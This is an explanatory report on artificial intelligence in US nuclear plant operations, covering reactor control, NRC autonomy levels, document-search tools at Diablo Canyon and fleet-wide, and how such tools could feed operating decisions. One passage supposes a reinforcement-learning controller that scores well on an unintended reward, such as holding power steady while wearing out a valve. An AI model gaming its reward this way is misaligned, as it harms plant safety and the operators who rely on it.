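# Artificial intelligence in nuclear plant operations: from document search to operating decisions

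## Who makes decisions at a nuclear plant, and what would it mean to give one to AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear plant operations is the use of software trained on data to run and maintain nuclear power stations. Plants in the United States already use it for office work such as searching documents, sorting defect reports and drafting paperwork. Its use at Diablo Canyon in California was the first to draw public concern. Using AI to advise the people at the controls or to move equipment would be different, because it would involve the software in operating decisions. An operating decision is a choice that changes the state of the plant or determines whether it may keep running, such as moving a control rod or declaring a pump unfit for service.

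The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Its website now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The change follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, and the two terms cover the same technologies.

### How a power reactor is controlled

A reactor makes heat by fission. A uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing neutrons that can split other nuclei. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* defines this chain reaction as self-sustaining when at least as many neutrons are released as are absorbed by other materials or escape. The heat boils water, the steam drives a turbine, and the turbine drives a generator.

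In a boiling-water reactor, water boils in the reactor itself. Diablo Canyon uses the other common type, the pressurized water reactor, which has two separate water circuits. The primary circuit carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators, where its hot water flows through thousands of tubes and boils the secondary circuit's water around them. Each main coolant pump moves roughly 100,000 gallons a minute. About one hundred support systems keep the two circuits working, according to *Pressurized Water Reactor (PWR) Systems*, a chapter of an NRC training manual. The fuel still needs cooling after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps producing heat.

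Control rods absorb neutrons. Pushing them into the core slows the chain reaction, and pulling them out speeds it up. Operators can get the same effect more slowly by adding boron to the coolant or removing it.

Much of the routine adjustment at a nuclear plant is already automatic. According to NRC's *Rod Control and Instrumentation*, the rod control system at Westinghouse-designed plants compares the average coolant temperature with a reference value that follows the turbine load. The system moves the rods in if the coolant is too hot and out if it is too cool, and adjusts their speed to the size of the difference. Pressure is also controlled automatically. Electric heaters boil a little more water when pressure falls, and a spray of cooler water condenses some steam when pressure rises. These controls are not AI, because they follow rules that an engineer chose and wrote down, and the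 engineer can say beforehand what the equipment will do for any reading.

A protection system, separate from these controllers, shuts the reactor down when a measured value crosses a preset limit. Engineers call this a trip or a scram, and an operator can also trip the reactor by hand. Electromagnets hold the rods up, and their current passes through two breakers in series. Opening either breaker cuts the current, and every rod falls into the core by gravity. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* divides the system into instruments, a logic cabinet with two parallel trains, the breakers and the rods. The instruments and logic cabinet are there to make sure that at least one breaker opens when it should.

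### Which decisions belong to whom

The people at the controls hold personal licences, which the NRC grants after an examination. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* describes two grades of licence, one for reactor operators and one for the senior reactor operators who supervise them. Operators move control rods, start and stop equipment, watch the instruments and carry out emergency procedures. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines the "controls" as the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power or reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away), and an operator as a person licensed to manipulate them.

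How much operators do by hand varies by reactor type. In a boiling water reactor, the operator moves the control rods with push buttons, and interlocks block any movement that could be unsafe in the plant's present condition. In a pressurized water reactor, the operator often leaves the rods under automatic control and steps in when needed. But operators withdraw the shutdown rods by hand before starting the reactor, and the automatic system can only drop them.

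Operators work from written procedures, which limit their freedom. The start-up sequence in NRC's *Plant Operations* includes starting the coolant pumps, bringing the chain reaction to the point where it sustains itself, and connecting the generator to the grid. In one step, operators switch the steam generators' water-level control to automatic. A licensed operator therefore already hands a task to a machine, at a specified step in a procedure and to a controller whose behaviour plant staff know.

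The technical specifications restrict operators even more. They are an appendix to the plant's licence and set safety limits for the most important measurements. If the plant exceeds one of these limits, it must shut down and cannot restart without formal NRC permission (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). The specifications also contain "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum equipment performance needed for safe operation. When the plant fails to meet one of these conditions, NRC rules require it either to shut the reactor down or to follow the remedial actions in the specifications until it meets the condition again.

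Deciding whether a piece of equipment still works is an operating decision. Suppose a worker finds oil under an emergency pump and writes a condition report, the plant's record of a defect or anomaly. Somebody must then judge whether the pump could still do its job in an accident, which the NRC calls an operability determination. The senior reactor operator on shift normally makes this judgment, but usually needs engineers to do the analysis. A wrong "yes" leaves the plant running with less protection than its licence requires, even though nobody in the control room has touched a control.

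Engineers and maintenance planners make a large share of the decisions that come before this one. Engineers judge whether a vibration reading means a worn bearing and how long the part will last. Planners decide which job comes first, which parts and instructions it needs, and when the plant can spare the equipment. Field staff, called auxiliary operators in the newer eCFR rules, work valves and pumps around the site. They don't manipulate the reactor's controls and need no licence. All of them can affect safety, mostly with a delay, through what they repair, postpone or overlook.

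### Bye's control loop

Andreas Bye, a researcher at the Norwegian institute IFE, maps this division of labour in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) to help decide where AI might be used. He defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, and he counts the human operators as part of it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but it is useful because it ties the requirements on a piece of software to where the software operates.

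The inner loop is ordinary process automation, in which a controller reads a measurement, compares it with a target and adjusts a valve or a heater. Bye gives the example of controlling the water level in a tank. He recalls a case from the chemical industry, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, in which engineers could not use a conventional controller for such a tank and trained a machine-learning agent instead. He reports that the trained agent worked perfectly. In a nuclear plant, he would want such an agent restricted to few inputs and few possible outputs, so that engineers could test it for its one task and other equipment could limit the damage if it failed.

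The safety loop surrounds the inner loop and handles emergency shutdown. Its designers have traditionally relied on diverse equipment, analog backups and mathematical proof of correctness, and the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics there. Bye concludes that the safety loop does not seem ready for AI. He allows one possible exception, citing R. Winther's proposal that an architecture may use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe, as long as the safety claim rests on conventional equipment working alongside it.

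The full loop adds the operators, in the control room and at local controls in the field. In this loop, AI could filter the many alarms that follow a disturbance, suggest a diagnosis, or carry out parts of a procedure. Bye also draws a path that bypasses the control room, for a plant that runs itself while operators keep some power to interrupt.

He places the off-line functions outside the loop, including maintenance, design work and the review of operating experience (the industry's shared records of past events). The Halden Project, the international research programme that supported his paper, was using early machine learning in the 1990s to check whether plant instruments were reading correctly. Off-line work differs from control-room work mainly in the user and the time available. A system engineer studying a pump's history can check an answer before anyone acts on it, while an operator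 facing a falling water level may have only minutes.

Four uses of AI can be placed on the map:

- **Finding a document.** An engineer asks for earlier failures of a certain valve and reads the reports that come back. This sits outside the loop.
- **Recommending a diagnosis.** The software reads live alarms and proposes a cause, and the operator decides what to do. It is inside the loop, although it moves nothing.
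- **Acting under supervision.** The software adjusts rods or pumps while an operator watches and can take over. It now has a direct effect on the plant.
- **Acting alone.** The software runs the plant on the path around the control room, and nobody has to watch.

A program's position on this map depends on how the plant uses it. Bye sees little regulatory concern in a language model that searches event reports for engineers. If the plant connects the same model to an advisory display in the control room, or to a remote centre whose experts can change the process directly, he would treat it as part of the control loop. A tool that works off-line can still cause harm, because a mistake in maintenance can leave a hidden fault in equipment that the plant will need months later. Risk analysts have long called such errors "type A" failures.

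Bye thinks plants should first define their operational boundaries, then set requirements for whatever technology works inside each one. He started from a conference slogan that AI would "redefine operational boundaries". He had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a paper from his abstract, but he discarded the draft, which fully supported the slogan.

### The NRC's autonomy levels

The NRC published its own scale in May 2023 in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261). The scale ranks uses of AI by how much of the decision stays with a person. The table gives the NRC's name for each level and its key wording. The plant examples are this report's own illustrations, because the NRC gave none for the individual levels.

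| Level and name | NRC wording | Example at a plant |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 0: AI Not Used** | "No AI or autonomy integration in systems or processes" | Conventional rod control follows the coolant temperature by a fixed rule. |
| **Level 1: Insight** (Human decision-making assisted by a machine) | AI for "optimization, operational guidance, or business process automation", if it "would not affect plant safety/security and control" | A search tool finds old condition reports for an engineer. |
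| **Level 2: Collaboration** (Human decision-making augmented by a machine) | "algorithms make recommendations that could affect plant safety/security and control"; these "are vetted and carried out by a human decisionmaker" | Software proposes a cause for a falling water level; the operator checks it and acts. |
| **Level 3: Operation** (Machine decision-making supervised by a human) | "algorithms make decisions and conduct operations with human oversight", where these "could affect plant safety/security and control" | A trained controller moves the control rods while an operator watches. |
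| **Level 4: Fully Autonomous** (Machine decision-making with no human intervention) | "the algorithm is responsible for operation, control, and intelligent adaptation", and works "without reliance on human intervention or oversight" | A remote reactor changes its power and copes with a failed pump with nobody on duty. |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is harder to identify than the step from Level 2 to Level 3, where a machine takes over the action from a person. Levels 1 and 2 both leave the decision with a human, and "operational guidance" belongs to Level 1 only if it would not affect safety or control. Somebody has to judge whether it would before assigning the level, and a vendor and an inspector might well disagree.

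The agency calls the levels "notional", and they are not binding. It says higher levels may require closer scrutiny. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023), presented at a public workshop for the NRC, lists autonomy as only one of eight characteristics. Safety significance is another, so a Level 3 controller on a system with no safety role could deserve less scrutiny than a Level 2 adviser on emergency cooling.

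The scale also depends on a distinction between automation and autonomy. Automation follows rules that people set in advance, and the NRC gives the protection system as an example. An autonomous system, as the strategic plan defines it, learns from data when to act and what to do. Dennis used a stricter definition, which requires the system to be able to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A tank controller that engineers trained once and then froze is autonomous under the plan's definition but might not be under his.

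### Three kinds of AI and how they fail

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers in text. Its characteristic failure is to make a false statement as fluently as a true one, for instance by describing a procedure step that does not exist. Bye notes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, whereas nuclear process control calls for failure rates of around one in a million. He does not say whether he means per use or per hour, so the comparison is rough, but the two failure rates are several orders of magnitude apart.

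A machine-learning classifier has the narrower job of assigning a measurement or report to a category, such as "needs prompt attention" or "routine". People can count its wrong choices using cases that experts have already labelled, which makes it easier to test than a model that writes free text. The measured error rate applies only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. If the plant replaces a pump with a different model, or workers start describing defects in other words, accuracy can fall without any visible fault in the classifier.

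Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually in a simulator, by scoring the actions it tries so that it gradually settles on those that score well. When the controller fails, it moves equipment in the wrong way. It may fail because the simulator differs from the real plant, or because the score rewarded something its designers did not intend, such as holding power steady in a way that wears out a valve.

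Bye observes that engineers can, to some extent, check that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output each time it receives the same input, and so treat it much like conventional software. That helps with testing, but a repeatable output can still be wrong. A classifier that misclassifies one kind of vibration will do so every time, at every plant that installed it. Repeatability also helps less if the model keeps learning in service, because the model will have changed since it was tested.

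### The three questions that define risk

Nuclear engineers compare such dangers with a method far older than the present interest in AI. The NRC defines risk by three questions, which the glossary entry NRC's *Probabilistic risk analysis* calls the risk triplet: what could go wrong, how probable that is, and what harm would follow. The definition goes back to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* writes it as a set:

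$$R = \{(S_i, L_i, X_i)\}_c$$

Here each *S* is a scenario, *L* is its likelihood and *X* is its consequence. Keeping the three separate matters because a single number can obscure the difference between frequent, minor accidents and rare, severe ones. The NRC illustrates this with a unicyclist, who falls often and gets up again, and a skydiver, whose parachute rarely fails but whose accident may be fatal.

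Bye applies the questions to the trained tank controller. Confining the controller limits what can go wrong, testing shows how likely failures are, and backup safety systems limit the consequences. All three answers depend on the controller having one small task and independent equipment backing it up.

A language model is harder to fit into the scheme. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in a thousand names the wrong valve. An engineer planning next month's work will probably check the answer against a drawing, and the mistake will likely waste an hour. An operator who asks the same question during a disturbance may close the wrong valve while the plant is losing cooling water. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, but the scenario, the chance that somebody catches the mistake and the harm if nobody does all differ. A figure for the model's accuracy therefore gives only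 part of the answer to the second question.

By the same reasoning, Bye thinks a reactor that runs without people might be acceptable deep underground in a remote place, or on the moon, where the worst accident would harm few people or none. He expects that normal industrial plants will still be required to have some human oversight.

The small *c* in the formula stands for "complete", meaning that the set is supposed to contain every scenario that matters. Analysts have decades of records on how pumps, valves and operators fail, but very few on how trained software fails inside a plant. Bye asks whether AI will bring common cause failures that nobody has thought to list. In a common cause failure, one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. He has no answer, and any scenario missing from the set is left out of the calculated risk, however likely it is.

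## What do plants use AI for today, and who is worried about the next step?

US nuclear plants use AI mainly for paperwork, outside Bye's control loop. Diablo Canyon was the first American plant to install a generative tool, which composes text, on site. Its owner and operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced the installation in November 2024. Few critics object to a search engine for engineers, but they ask what PG&E and its supplier will want the software to do next.

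### Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon

The tool, Neutron Enterprise, comes from Atomic Canyon, a startup in San Luis Obispo, the plant's home county. Trey Lauderdale founded the company in 2023, after building and selling a business that let hospital staff communicate by iPhone. He began formal talks with PG&E in the spring of 2024, and his employees then shadowed plant workers for a few weeks to see where they lost time.

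Diablo Canyon's two reactors supply nearly 9 per cent of California's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*. PG&E had planned to close them in 2024 and 2025, but a 2022 state law allowed them to run until 2030. Staff then had to prepare an application to the NRC of about 3,000 pages, at short notice, from databases that hold some 2 billion pages. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, estimates in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* that employees spend around 15,000 hours a year searching for documents. That is roughly the working year of seven or eight people. One recent investigation into a problem with a single valve lasted 181 working days.

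PG&E planned to introduce the tool in stages. It installed eight Nvidia H100 processors at the plant at the end of 2024. When CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported on the project in April 2025, the first users could search only public NRC records. PG&E forecast a "full deployment" for the third quarter of that year, according to *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*, the version of the report published by The Markup, CalMatters' investigative arm. More employees would then have access, and the software would also search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports.

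The later stage had at least begun by December 2025. Jordan Tyman, who oversees the project at the plant, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that staff now had a search tool that covered Diablo Canyon's own documents as well as the NRC's. Zawalick said productivity was higher "in certain areas". In August 2026, Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* described Atomic Canyon's work at the plant as ongoing. None of these accounts gives the number of users, the hours saved or the share of searches that missed something important. PG&E had told Utility Dive in November 2024 that it would have no hard data on savings until the tool had been in use for some time. The benefits reported so far are therefore the impressions of managers who chose the product.

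### How the search works

Many of the plant's older records are scans, some of them made from microfiche. Optical character recognition turns these images into searchable text. Atomic Canyon's FERMI models then convert each passage into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts a worker's question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An engineer should then be able to ask for a valve's history without knowing the part number it was filed under.

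The software writes text only in the last step, when a large language model receives the question and the fetched passages and composes an answer or a summary from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge that a language model makes things up when it receives the wrong content, which is why his team built the retrieval models first.

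The company first tried commercial AI models, but they handled nuclear jargon and abbreviations poorly, so it trained its own, called FERMI. The training data was the NRC's public archive of more than 3 million documents, or about 53 million pages. Oak Ridge, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, gave the company 20,000 hours of processor time on the Frontier supercomputer. The company used part of that time on models that take in longer stretches of text. According to Klafter, doubling the length roughly halves the data the system has to index and doubles its speed.

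Atomic Canyon claims that FERMI's results are 40 per cent more accurate than those of "existing solutions". Utility Dive, which printed the figure, did not say which products the company had compared FERMI with or how it had measured accuracy. FERMI is open source, so outsiders can test the retrieval models, but not the complete tool on Diablo Canyon's private records, where a missed document would matter most.

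Neutron Enterprise runs on the plant's own servers with no cloud connection, so sensitive documents stay on the site. This protects the records from outsiders but does not make the software's answers more accurate. Lauderdale told CalMatters that if the software fails to find something, workers can go back to searching the old way. If a summary is wrong, they can still read the original document, which remains unchanged.

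Both points are fair, but they help only a worker who suspects a problem. If the archive holds ten reports of a certain pump failing and the search returns nine, the list looks complete, and an engineer has no obvious reason to repeat the search by hand. How much a missing report matters depends on what the engineer is about to decide. "Document search" covers everything from finding a training manual to checking whether a defect has disabled a pump before.

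### NIVA and the rest of the fleet

AI has since spread well beyond one plant. In 2026 nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer to bring AI into their operations, and most accepted, according to an October IEEE Spectrum article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These figures don't show how many people at each plant use the software or what they use it for.

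The most widely offered AI tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Three industry bodies developed it with Atomic Canyon, which they chose through a competition opened in 2025. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plant owners review one another's performance and share operating experience, sponsors the project. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) manages it, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, contributes technical work. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), slides that EPRI's Robert Austin presented to the NRC in March, lists an oversight committee drawn from these bodies and five power companies, including PG&E.

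After a six-month pilot, NIVA became available on August 18, 2026 to the plants that belong to the three bodies. It has two working parts:

- **The Knowledge Assistant** answers questions in plain language from NRC guides, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports.
- **The Operating Experience Assistant** searches the industry's records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and lets the user ask follow-up questions about the results.

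Answers cite the records behind them so readers can check them. FERMI does the retrieval here too. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, the company's NIVA product covers the industry's shared knowledge, while its Neutron product works inside one plant, using that plant's licence documents, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Axios reports that Atomic Canyon now hopes to sell more plant-specific contracts like the one at Diablo Canyon. A tool that advises on a particular pump would need that pump's history, so any move towards operating decisions is more likely to come through such contracts than through NIVA.

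The pilot's users included Constellation Energy, which runs the country's largest nuclear fleet. Atomic Canyon (2026) said in its press release that users had already started to see benefits, but gave no figures for accuracy or time saved. Constellation was more reserved and spoke of "exploring" how such tools could help employees. Austin had marked every screenshot in his slides as unverified output. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International went further and wrote that field-testing at Diablo Canyon had proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors. It cited no test results, and one installation with no published error count could not prove the claim.

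Nuclearn, a startup that competes with Atomic Canyon, sells software that also sorts condition reports automatically, according to Latitude Media. IEEE Spectrum reports that Nuclearn has more than 65 US partners, whereas *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* (De Chant, 2025) gives the company's figure as more than 65 reactors worldwide. A Department of Energy team also used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.

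The industry is buying AI mostly because of staffing problems. Jerrold Vincent, Nuclearn's co-founder and finance chief, told IEEE Spectrum that plants have ageing equipment and an ageing workforce, and that their intricate regulation and maintenance systems suit AI well. Lauderdale told Axios that he saw no way for the industry to expand as planned unless generative AI helped its workers do more. Both men sell AI to the industry, but Axios's own reporting also describes the shortage of engineers they cite. The shortage gives plants a lasting reason to hand more work to AI once the first tools seem to perform well.

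### What NIVA cannot touch

IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, says that "so far" NIVA and Nuclearn's language models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". NIVA can't move a rod, open a valve or change a setpoint. Descriptions by Atomic Canyon and its partners are consistent with this. They name only documents and event records as NIVA's material and mention no live plant measurements or link to the controls.

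"Operations" has two meanings in the IEEE Spectrum article. According to the article, reactors have accepted AI into their operations, meaning the plant's daily business, but the same AI stays away from operations, meaning running the reactor. Atomic Canyon likewise advertises NIVA for "operational workflows". These statements can all be true. But an operability determination on a damaged pump doesn't fit neatly into either meaning, because it is desk work that can force a shutdown. A promise to keep AI out of operations therefore leaves unclear whether an engineer may use NIVA to prepare that determination.

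The separation also depends partly on what people decide to connect. Austin's diagram of the planned system includes the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of letting a language model use other programs and data sources. His slides list only document collections and event databases as sources to search. The standard would work equally well with a maintenance system or a store of sensor readings, if a plant connected one and its security rules allowed it.

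### The critics' concerns

Tamara Kneese directs a programme on climate, technology and justice at Data & Society, a non-profit research group. She accepted that AI could make a narrowly designed document search more efficient, but doubted that a plant would keep generative AI to that one task. "I don't really trust that it would stop there," she told CalMatters. She added that trusting PG&E to use generative AI safely in a nuclear setting deserved more scrutiny. Her doubt rests on a prediction about how organisations behave once they have adopted a tool, so it would apply even if the tool had no faults.

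Dawn Addis, the Democratic state assemblymember for San Luis Obispo, had "many unanswered questions" about safety, oversight and jobs. She wanted guardrails, especially at highly sensitive sites such as Diablo Canyon. On jobs, Lauderdale later said that AI should help workers do more and never replace them. Vincent's account of Nuclearn's first product is harder to reconcile with that. He told Latitude Media that a team at each plant used to process condition reports and that his software can do this automatically, although he presented it as saving the team's time.

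Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, worried more about the state of government. The governor had vetoed his broad AI safety bill the year before. Wiener welcomed the Diablo Canyon tool if it made daily work more efficient, but he called for great care over "broader AI decision-making" and wanted to "beef up government capacity to set standards" for AI in places such as nuclear plants. In November 2024, the NRC's inspector general had similarly listed planning for AI's effects on nuclear safety and security among the agency's nine major challenges.

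The NRC is rewriting its AI strategy. At an agency workshop in September 2026, its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she wanted to hear that inspectors spent less time on administration and that reviewers found information faster, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. These goals concern the NRC's own use of AI. Using such tools every day may help the agency learn to judge them better, but Wiener asked for standards for plants, and Carusone didn't address those in her remarks.

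Most of the other politicians CalMatters asked were content with the tool as it stood. Heather Moreno, a county supervisor, called it a good first step because PG&E would not use it for operations. Her colleague Bruce Gibson thought the use made sense but asked PG&E to be open and give the public regular updates. Their support depended on the tool's limits in early 2025, so it can't count as approval of any wider use.

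### The replies from the vendor, the utility and the safety committee

Responding to the fear of AI control, Lauderdale told CalMatters there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". The reporters pointed to the words "right now", and he did not rule it out permanently. He expected that AI would not run nuclear plants "for a very long time", and said the industry would "absolutely" want regulation once applications introduced risk.

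By October 2026 he had apparently hardened his position. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports his view that regulation and risk will keep AI from making decisions about plant operations in both the short and the long term. He still described the human role in terms of time, saying that people would take part in plant operations for a very, very long while. His statements are good evidence of what he intends to sell, but they don't bind a later owner of the company or a plant that buys from someone else.

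Zawalick called Neutron Enterprise a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". Bradley Fox, Nuclearn's chief executive, told De Chant that nobody was proposing to let an AI run a reactor. Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee, also believes the nuclear industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025).

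The most independent reply came from the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body that inspects the plant and makes recommendations. Its lawyer, Bob Rathie, told CalMatters that the committee first learned of the project from the press. A committee representative then went on two fact-finding visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, and met the PG&E staff involved. The committee concluded that the plant's use of AI was "positive" and said it had no safety concerns at the time.

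That finding deserves weight because the committee has no product to sell. But both visits took place months before PG&E planned to open the tool to the plant's own procedures and reports, so the committee could judge that later stage only from plans. The project also surprised the plant's own safety committee, although Lauderdale said he briefed the NRC voluntarily because "surprises are bad" for a newcomer to the industry. Zawalick met the NRC's working group on AI in December 2024 and had not discussed AI regulation with the agency again by the time of the CalMatters report. The committee learned of this deliberately cautious first project from the news, so it might not hear at all about a small software update two years later.

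### Announced plans and critics' inferences

In November 2024, before the public questions began, the same executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the software could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating nuclear plants. Zawalick named data analysis, maintenance, operations, design and engineering as possible uses. She called the tool a "copilot" when describing this future, and five months later she used the same word to explain how little it would decide. The two statements are compatible, since a copilot in every department could still leave every decision to a person, but the term doesn't define how much the tool may decide.

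The 2024 remarks don't amount to a plan for AI control either. Nobody gave a date or mentioned moving equipment. Lauderdale gave a modest example of a wider use, in which cameras and augmented-reality headsets would help construction workers document what they had built. He later told CalMatters that, as trust in the product grew, "we will pick other non-risky activities that will take off one-by-one". This resembles the gradual spread Kneese predicted, except that Lauderdale expects each addition to be harmless.

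Tyman told Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2025 that Diablo Canyon next aimed to use the search tool to develop procedures, train staff and carry out assessments, but he gave no date.

NIVA's third part, a troubleshooting assistant, would be the larger step. In March 2026, Austin said it would produce AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions, and scheduled it for the second quarter. In August it was still in development, and Atomic Canyon was aiming to start a pilot before the end of the year. It is unclear whether that pilot has begun. Nuclear Engineering International describes software that would lead plant staff step by step through a mechanical problem and suggest which parts might have failed, with citations to check before anyone takes physical action. The magazine gives no source for this detail, and the press release mentions only guidance through technical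 questions "using vetted information". Even by that more cautious description, users would be asking what to do about faulty equipment, a question neither of the present assistants is meant to answer.

No one at PG&E, Atomic Canyon or the industry bodies has announced an AI that controls a reactor or makes operating decisions, and the critics haven't claimed otherwise. The critics infer that useful tools are given new tasks faster than anyone reviews them. The claim that tools gain tasks quickly has held up fairly well. In under two years, the technology went from searching public records at one plant to a product for the whole fleet, with a diagnostic module on the way. Whether review has lagged behind is harder to judge, because the troubleshooting pilot is restricted and has an industry oversight committee, but the companies have published little about what that committee would require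 before approving a wider release.

The open dispute is therefore about advice. Zhao favours using AI for decision support but wants to leave decision-making to people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI*. Austin's slides list "decision support" among NIVA's aims. Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, expects AI to take a greater role in nuclear operations but warns in Communications of the ACM against overreliance on models that people don't fully understand.

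On the NRC's scale, today's search tools normally belong at Level 1. A suggested repair plan for a degraded emergency pump would fit the wording of Level 2, unlike the same plan for an office air conditioner. The troubleshooting assistant could therefore change levels when the same engineer asks a different question, without any software change or notice to the user.

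## How could a document tool come to shape operating decisions?

A search tool can affect plant equipment only through the people who read its answers and write instructions for others. An engineer may base a work order on the tool's summary, and a technician may then carry out that order on an emergency pump. Bye asks whether plants have "hidden links" of this kind between off-line work and the running reactor, and there are at least five candidates.

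Utilities and vendors already describe AI that supplies material for maintenance instructions, helps with troubleshooting and sorts condition reports. One vendor says its software is ready to draft the screening of plant changes. Bye raises live control-room advice drawn from past events only as a possibility. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell or use the tools, and these companies report no case in which an AI mistake disabled equipment, so the ways these uses could go wrong are conjecture.

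### A summary read in place of the procedure

Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, introduced an AI tool for searching its operating experience in June 2025. Burkett (2025), a communications manager at the company, writes in *AI at work* that staff use it when they troubleshoot equipment and prepare work packages, the instructions and supporting documents for a maintenance job. Work planners can use a second tool to make sure a package includes the right safety information. AI output therefore already feeds into maintenance instructions, although Burkett doesn't describe anyone working from an AI summary alone.

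Suppose a planner asks a document tool to summarize the procedure for replacing a pump seal. The procedure has twelve steps and a note that, on one pump model, the technician must also reopen a small valve on the line that cools the bearings. The summary gives the twelve steps correctly but omits the note. A supervisor approves the work package, and the technician follows it exactly. All three people have read the instructions, but only someone who opens the original procedure could notice the omission.

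Jerrold Vincent of the vendor Nuclearn told Nuclear Engineering International that users verify and edit each result before submitting it, and can click a citation to see which revision of a document it came from. He also said, "Our AI doesn't hallucinate because it's grounded in context." But citations don't help users notice a passage that the answer left out.

Vincent also reported that users say the software makes them more confident that they haven't missed something, but he gave no figure for how often searches miss something. Nuclearn's customers also use its software to write and validate procedures, and one team halved its preparation time. An error in a procedure would be harder to catch than one in a summary, because people would normally check the summary against the procedure.

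### Latent failures

The closed valve in this example is a latent failure, a fault that has no visible effect until the plant needs the equipment. Most emergency pumps stand idle in normal operation. The technician finishes the job in March, and the control room shows the pump as available, so the plant's records overstate its protection for the next six months. In June, operators run the pump for ten minutes as a routine test, and it passes because the bearings take an hour to overheat. In September, the plant loses its normal cooling, and the pump starts but seizes an hour later.

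A wrong action in the control room usually changes a reading within seconds or minutes, which gives the crew a chance to reverse the action. A latent failure gives no such signal, so someone has to find it through an inspection or a test that exercises the broken part.

Plants install spare pumps so that they can survive the loss of one. If the planner reuses the same package for the second pump, the same omission leaves both pumps with a closed valve, which is a common cause failure. Planners can also make this mistake with an ordinary document, but a shared AI tool could make it more common, because planners who ask similar questions may get the same incomplete answer.

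Bye reports that many analysts are discussing whether latent failures will make up a larger share of the risk in future. He cites the use of AI in plant design, where a model's assumptions may turn out to be false and leave faults for operators to handle. The extra time that off-line work allows wouldn't have helped in the pump example, because nobody had a reason to look for the valve during the months available.

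### A troubleshooting assistant narrows the causes

NIVA's planned troubleshooting assistant would suggest which parts might have failed, and some plants already use other AI for similar work. Southern Nuclear's *Empowering People, Enhancing Operations* slides give equipment troubleshooting as a sample use of Microsoft's Copilot, which combines vendor manuals, company files and web material. GPS Daily's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* reports Nuclearn's claims that its Gamma2 model is assisting operations at 23 reactors and that staff use it for root cause analyses, among other tasks. The company also claims time savings of up to 98 per cent on troubleshooting and paperwork, and describes a case in which the model drew on 20 years of records to find a solution within one shift.

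The risk is that the list may leave out the real cause. For example, suppose a pump starts to vibrate. The assistant searches old reports, finds that worn bearings explain most such cases, and lists worn bearings first. The engineer orders an inspection, which finds some wear, as it would on many old pumps. A new bearing reduces the vibration for a while, but the real cause, a partly blocked inlet, is still there.

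The engineer or any colleague who reviews the diagnosis can still catch the mistake, and the test after the repair can still reveal it. But the reviewer is likely to start from the same list, and the citations will show only that bearings have failed before. Old records also contain misdiagnoses, which the assistant may present as precedents. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would make a second look less likely.

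The diagnosis can then determine whether the plant may keep running. If the bearing is slightly worn, the engineer may conclude that the pump would still work in an accident. A blocked inlet could lead to the opposite conclusion and trigger the remedial actions in the technical specifications. The senior reactor operator makes the operability determination but relies on the engineer's analysis, so a document tool could influence that decision even if the operator never uses the tool.

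An assistant could also lengthen the list of suspected causes. An engineer two years into the job may think only of the bearing, while the records include three cases of blocked inlets. The effect depends largely on whether engineers write down their own suspected causes before they see the software's.

### An event search becomes live advice

Bye names no plant that has connected its search of past events to live advice for operators, but some of the parts already exist. In one sample question in Southern Nuclear's slides, an operator preparing for an upcoming test asks about past events involving Vogtle's electric fire pump. Because this is preparation, there is time to check the answer. The slides also list connections between Nuclearn's assistant and condition reports, work orders and eSOMS, a program that plants use for shift logs and similar records.

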